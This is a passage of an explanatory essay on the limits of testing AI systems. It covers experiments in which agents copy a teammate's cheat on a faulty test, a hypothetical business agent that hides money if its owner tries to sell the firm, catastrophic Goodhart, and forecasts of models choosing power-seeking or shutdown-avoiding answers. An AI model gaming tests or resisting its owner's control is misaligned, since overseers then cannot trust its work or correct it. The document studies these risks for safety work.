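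Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had marked each program as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Catching the cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code still showed other agents how to pass, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves.

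Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without any label. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but was 12% after three rounds when they posted warnings about the faulty test.

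Whether the cheating lasted depended on what the agents could still see. In one experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if the first agent's record had been empty. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on the second problem.

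The experiments are strong evidence that a group can behave very differently from its members on their own, but weak evidence that it will develop a long-term goal. The agents copied a way to pass a test and mostly stopped once they could no longer see it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results also differed by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that another team found Claude Opus 4.7 much more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy a teammate's cheat, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

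### Testing the parts and testing the whole

Dividing work into short, checkable tasks has advantages. A developer can run a one-hour task thousands of times and compare the results with known answers, which is impossible for a ten-year plan. The parts usually communicate in text that people can read. The owner can replace one part without retraining the others. In Chen's experiment, changing the model that wrote the summaries from DeepSeek to GLM reduced GLM's violations from 53% to 7%.

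The disadvantage is that there are many more combinations than parts. Chen tested nine of the 49 pairs of summariser and agent that his seven models could form. A firm with 20 components has 190 pairs, not counting variations in what the components have written in shared files over the past year.

Tests of single parts can sometimes reveal these failures. Vaid often tested one agent at a time by giving it a prepared record. In another test, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who saw an empty record and no such sentence. A tester who knows what a component will read in use can give it the same material, but this is hard to know in advance because the other components produce much of that material only once the system is running.

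Some of the remedies add little overhead. When the software copied the rule back into the context after every summary, violations in Chen's main experiment fell to zero, and agents in a separate test still completed 99% of permitted actions. The copying added about 47 tokens. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after the work passes hidden tests. Both remedies address failures that someone has already identified.

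To find unknown failures, a firm has to observe the whole system for a long time. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking a surrogate. The owner in the discount example could keep a random group of customers away from the pricing model for a year. With 2,000 customers in each group, the fall in retention from 36% to 31% would be more than three times the standard error, so the owner would probably notice it. But the result would take a year, and if the pricing model had kept changing its tactics, the experiment would show only their combined effect.

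## Rare situations and the limits of testing

Even a year-long experiment on a whole system may not include the situations that matter most. Suppose the business agent serves its owner well, except that it would move the firm's money out of reach if the owner tried to sell the company. Owners rarely sell, so this behavior would probably not appear in the 30-day training tasks or during a year in a real shop. Training would therefore barely penalize the goal behind it.

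### Why some failures are rare

An outlier can lie within the training distribution. If one simulated firm in 10,000 has a warehouse fire, 50,000 training tasks include about five fires. The agent gets little practice with fires, but more tasks from the same simulator would give it more practice.

If the programmers left fires out of the simulator, a million more tasks would not include any. Fires are then out of distribution. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) gives examples of such novelty, including COVID in chest X-rays, one-wheeled electric boards on roads used by automated cars, and a car that loses its power steering. In the last case, the road looks the same as before, but the car's actions no longer have their usual effects.

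A common situation can also have a rare, disastrous result. Suppose the agent signs supply contracts every week, and one in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit that bankrupts the firm. The agent has much experience with contracts but almost none with such lawsuits. A program that flags unfamiliar situations would not help, because the disastrous contract looks like all the others.

### What a clean test record shows

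Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability p. Its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which for large n is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0003. The true rate may be much lower, but at a million uses a day, this result is compatible with up to 300 failures a day. If the system fails once in 100,000 uses, testers have a 90% chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 trials, but a million uses a day would still produce about ten failures.

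Some activities require far lower rates. *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) gives an acceptable risk of one death in 100 million hours for a heavy truck on a freeway. Showing that a driverless truck meets this standard would take about 300 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 1,000 trucks driving day and night. A single death would raise the requirement to about 474 million hours. If the developers changed the software during testing, they would have to start again or find another way to show that the change had not made the trucks more dangerous.

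These bounds apply only if the trials come from the same distribution as the real uses. Suppose the business agent mishandles every sale in a foreign currency, and such sales make up one case in 10,000. There is a 37% chance that 10,000 tests will include none. If exports then grow until 5% of a million daily sales are in foreign currencies, the agent will fail 50,000 times a day, rather than the bound's maximum of 300. Dietterich warns that such failures of coverage can make errors arbitrarily large.

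The trials must also be independent, and copies of one model are not. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same agent, and each copy has a 0.03% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, one copy fails about every three days. If all the copies share a weakness to one kind of event, they all fail on the same day, once every nine years on average. The average rate is the same, but banks and repair staff who can handle one failure every few days may not be able to handle 1,000 at once.

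Copies tested at the same time also share the same economy, much as the 10,000 historical firms shared the same few recessions, so their combined record provides less evidence than the same number of independent tests would.

### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis, all copies of one system, got into difficulty at the same time. Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. A car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can proceed, and it waits for the answer.

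In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal, the remote workers took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, although some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

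The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and asking for confirmation had worked well in smaller outages. The difference this time was the number of cars asking at once. Suppose the remote workers can answer 100 requests an hour. They can keep up with 90 an hour, but if 150 an hour arrive, the backlog grows by 50 an hour, and after two hours a new request has to wait an hour. Testing one car at one dark traffic light could not have revealed this problem.

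The power cut also made the delays more harmful. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than on an average day. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours, mostly on hold. The agency cautions that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

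The incident shows how a policy that works thousands of times can fail when a rare event affects every copy at once. It is not evidence of a wrong goal, because the cars were following their design. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers had to call the same hotline five times during another emergency. SFMTA says that Waymo addressed the problem only after a text from the mayor.

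Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. These changes should help in another power cut, but other unusual conditions have caused new problems. In November 2026, robotaxis blocked traffic because they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The same week, California ordered Waymo's cars off its freeways after encounters with construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had argued after the power cut that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake (Insurance Journal, *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

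### Heavy tails

Counting failures treats them all as equally bad, but a business agent can lose $100 or the whole firm. How much the worst cases matter depends on how quickly larger losses become less likely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition. A quantity X has a *heavy tail* if, for every t > 0,

eᵗˣ × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows.

In words, the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Otherwise the tail is light.

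Suppose two firms each lose an average of $1,000 a month to accidents. The first firm's losses have a light tail, and the chance that they exceed x dollars in a month is e^(−x/1000). The second firm's losses have a heavy tail, and the chance is (91/x)^1.1 for any x above 91.

| | Light tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly loss | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Loss in the median month | $693 | $171 |
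| Chance of losing more than $100,000 in a month | about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | about 1 in 2,200 |

The second firm does better in most months, but about half of its average loss comes from months with losses above $100,000, which occur about once in 185 years. An owner who watched it for 200 months would have a 91% chance of seeing no such month, and would then probably estimate the average loss at about $500, half the true figure. An average measured in a test may therefore leave out the ruinous losses entirely, and even the true average does not show that they occasionally happen.

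Kwa and colleagues note that when two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, the cause is usually one extreme value rather than two fairly large ones. A very bad year at the second firm would therefore most likely result from one terrible accident, with little warning in the months before.

### Extreme errors in a reward

Training can actively seek out extreme cases. Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts human ratings. The reward model makes mistakes, so they also penalise the language model for moving too far from the *base model* it started as. They measure the distance by the KL divergence,

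KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) is the trained model's probability of producing the output x and Q(x) is the base model's.

Kwa and colleagues ask whether this penalty ensures good results. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the output's true value and X is the reward model's error. Training maximises the average of U, minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Whether the penalty works depends largely on the tail of X among the base model's outputs.

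To see why, imagine a model that almost always behaves like the base model. In a share c/t of cases, however, it produces an output whose error is greater than t. This raises the average error by about c or more. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log(1/P(X > t)).

If the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t increases. The following figures are for c = 10, with P(X > t) = 1/t² as the heavy tail and e⁻ᵗ as the light one:

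| Size of error, t | Share of outputs with a larger error | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy-tailed error, some policies can therefore earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. If true value has a light tail, these policies end up no more useful than the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Such a policy would also be hard to detect. In the second row of the table, only one output in 100,000 is abnormal, so 10,000 tests would have a 90% chance of finding no abnormal outputs.

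The result is more favourable if the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit. Weakening the penalty then makes the average true value grow without limit. Independence matters as much as the tails. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the reward model makes errors only on outputs of middling quality. The errors have a light tail and average zero, yet the highest-scoring outputs are still mediocre ones that the reward model overrated. Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models probably violate the independence condition.

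They also tested two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They then searched for texts with unusually high scores and found none that would make the heavy-tailed strategy worthwhile. Producing the best text they found 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so more extreme errors might exist.

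The theorem shows that bad policies with high reward exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded reward prevents this particular failure. But if the business agent's reward caps losses at $10,000, the agent has no incentive to prefer a $10,000 loss to bankruptcy. This matters because financial returns are known to have heavy tails.

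### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers can use a test to estimate how likely a system is to fail, as well as to see whether it did. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that produces a safe answer once may produce a dangerous one on the thousandth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the small probabilities of such answers to predict failures that had not yet occurred.

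For each prompt in a test set, they measured the *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ,

and estimates the constants C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose Q is e⁻⁸ (0.0003) for 100 prompts and e⁻⁴ (0.018) for 1,000. Each tenfold increase halves the exponent, so the forecast is e⁻² (0.14) for 10,000 prompts and e⁻¹ (0.37) for 100,000.

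Jones and colleagues first tried this on prompts that asked how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the single most dangerous prompt were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities instead of only the highest, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

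The second test bears more directly on an AI's goals. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. They asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of its highest probability of choosing the misaligned answer were off by an average of 0.05. The average error was 0.14 in the case where a developer most needs a forecast, when no instructions in the smaller sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely choice.

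These results suggest that developers can anticipate some failures before they occur. However, the method assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test it under distribution shift or against attackers who adapt. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the sample, but deployed models can receive billions of prompts a day. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from its actions.

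The method also needs a signal to extrapolate. If an agent's chance of hiding money is exactly zero until its owner tries to sell the firm, tests that don't include a sale will show no rising probabilities. Developers could instead search directly for prompts that cause the behaviour. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find prompts too strange ever to occur in use and can miss prompts that will occur.

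### Occasional failures on easy questions

A high average score can hide inconsistency even on simple tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

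The models' best results over four tries were almost perfect, so the leading models usually had the ability to answer but sometimes didn't use it. The gap between best and consistent performance ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on questions about text and symbols.

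Kelly and colleagues selected the questions partly because at least one of five models had failed them, so the scores do not show how often models fail on ordinary questions. A few tries per question also can't measure a failure that occurs once in a million tries. But the result matters for a business agent that reads thousands of delivery notes or invoices a year. An owner who knew only the 97% average could not tell whether the agent occasionally misreads invoices from any supplier or always misreads those from one supplier. Having the agent read each invoice several times would help only with the first problem.

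### Wider training

Developers can reduce the risk by deliberately training and testing on rare situations, which can be far more efficient than waiting for them to occur. Suppose a warehouse fire affects one firm in 10,000, and the developers run 1,000 simulated fires without a failure. The upper bound on the agent's failure rate in a fire is 0.003, so the bound on failures caused by fires is 0.003 × 0.0001, or three in ten million firms. Ordinary testing would need about ten million trials without a failure to establish the same bound.

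The calculation relies on knowing how common fires are and simulating them accurately. Above all, it relies on someone having thought of fires, just as someone had to think of moving the coin in CoinRun. Dietterich recommends that engineers list the conditions in which a system will operate and collect data for each, but he notes that general-purpose AI has no defined set of conditions except in narrow applications.

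Broader training may help with situations that nobody has listed. Dietterich argues that a network trained on a great variety of images is more likely to have features that can represent a new kind of vehicle, although he does not measure how much this reduces failures. He also warns that engineered systems tend to be "robust yet fragile". Designers who optimise for cost or weight often produce systems that cope well with known hazards but have little margin for others. Similarly, a business agent trained to maximise profit in simulated recessions might keep just enough cash for those recessions and too little for an earthquake.

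### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A system could instead recognise that a situation is unfamiliar and ask for help. Researchers measure how well a system detects unfamiliar inputs by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. This chance is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Dietterich reports values from 0.73 to 0.91 for one of the better methods in image recognition.

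Dietterich explains that this method detects the absence of familiar features more than the presence of new ones. An elephant with wings would still look like an elephant to the network, because its head and trunk activate the usual features. The business agent's second year might similarly escape notice, since each day's orders and invoices could look normal. Newer models are much better at detecting novelty, but Dietterich says that no method can guarantee catching all of it.

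Detecting rare events also produces many false alarms. Suppose one decision in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 10% of ordinary decisions. Among 100,000 decisions, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 9,990. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real, and the owner might soon stop reading them.

The San Francisco power cut shows that detection can succeed without preventing harm. The cars often detected their own uncertainty and requested human help, but people could not respond quickly enough. A system that relies on such requests therefore needs either enough staff for days when many copies send them at once, or a safe action it can take while it waits.

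### Reversible actions

Preferring actions that people can undo would limit the damage from failures that nobody foresaw. However, even stopping a car can be only partly reversible. Most of the stopped Waymo cars drove on by themselves, but nobody could undo the ambulance's 40-minute delay. Whether waiting is harmless depends on what else is happening, which an agent in an unfamiliar situation may not be able to judge well.

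Withdrawing a system in advance can avoid this problem. On 23 November 2026, Waymo paused its Bay Area service before a forecast storm, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Cars in a depot can't block an ambulance. This works only if people can forecast the event and passengers have another way to travel. An owner can't easily withdraw an agent that handles all of a firm's contracts and payments.

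Limits on each action are often more practical. If the business agent cannot lose more than $10,000 on any single decision, and it makes 10,000 representative and independent decisions without a loss, the 95% upper bound on its probability of a loss is about 0.0003 per decision. Its average loss is then bounded at 0.0003 × $10,000, or $3 per decision. Without the limit, the same record would give no upper bound on the average loss, because a single failure could cost any amount.

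A limit on each decision doesn't stop small losses from adding up, such as when the agent puts off repairs every day for ten years. It also doesn't stop 1,000 copies from making the same $10,000 mistake on the same morning. An owner could add a limit on total losses, and a developer could release new versions to a few firms at a time. Both measures have a drawback, since the agent would also have to ask permission for large investments that would have paid off.
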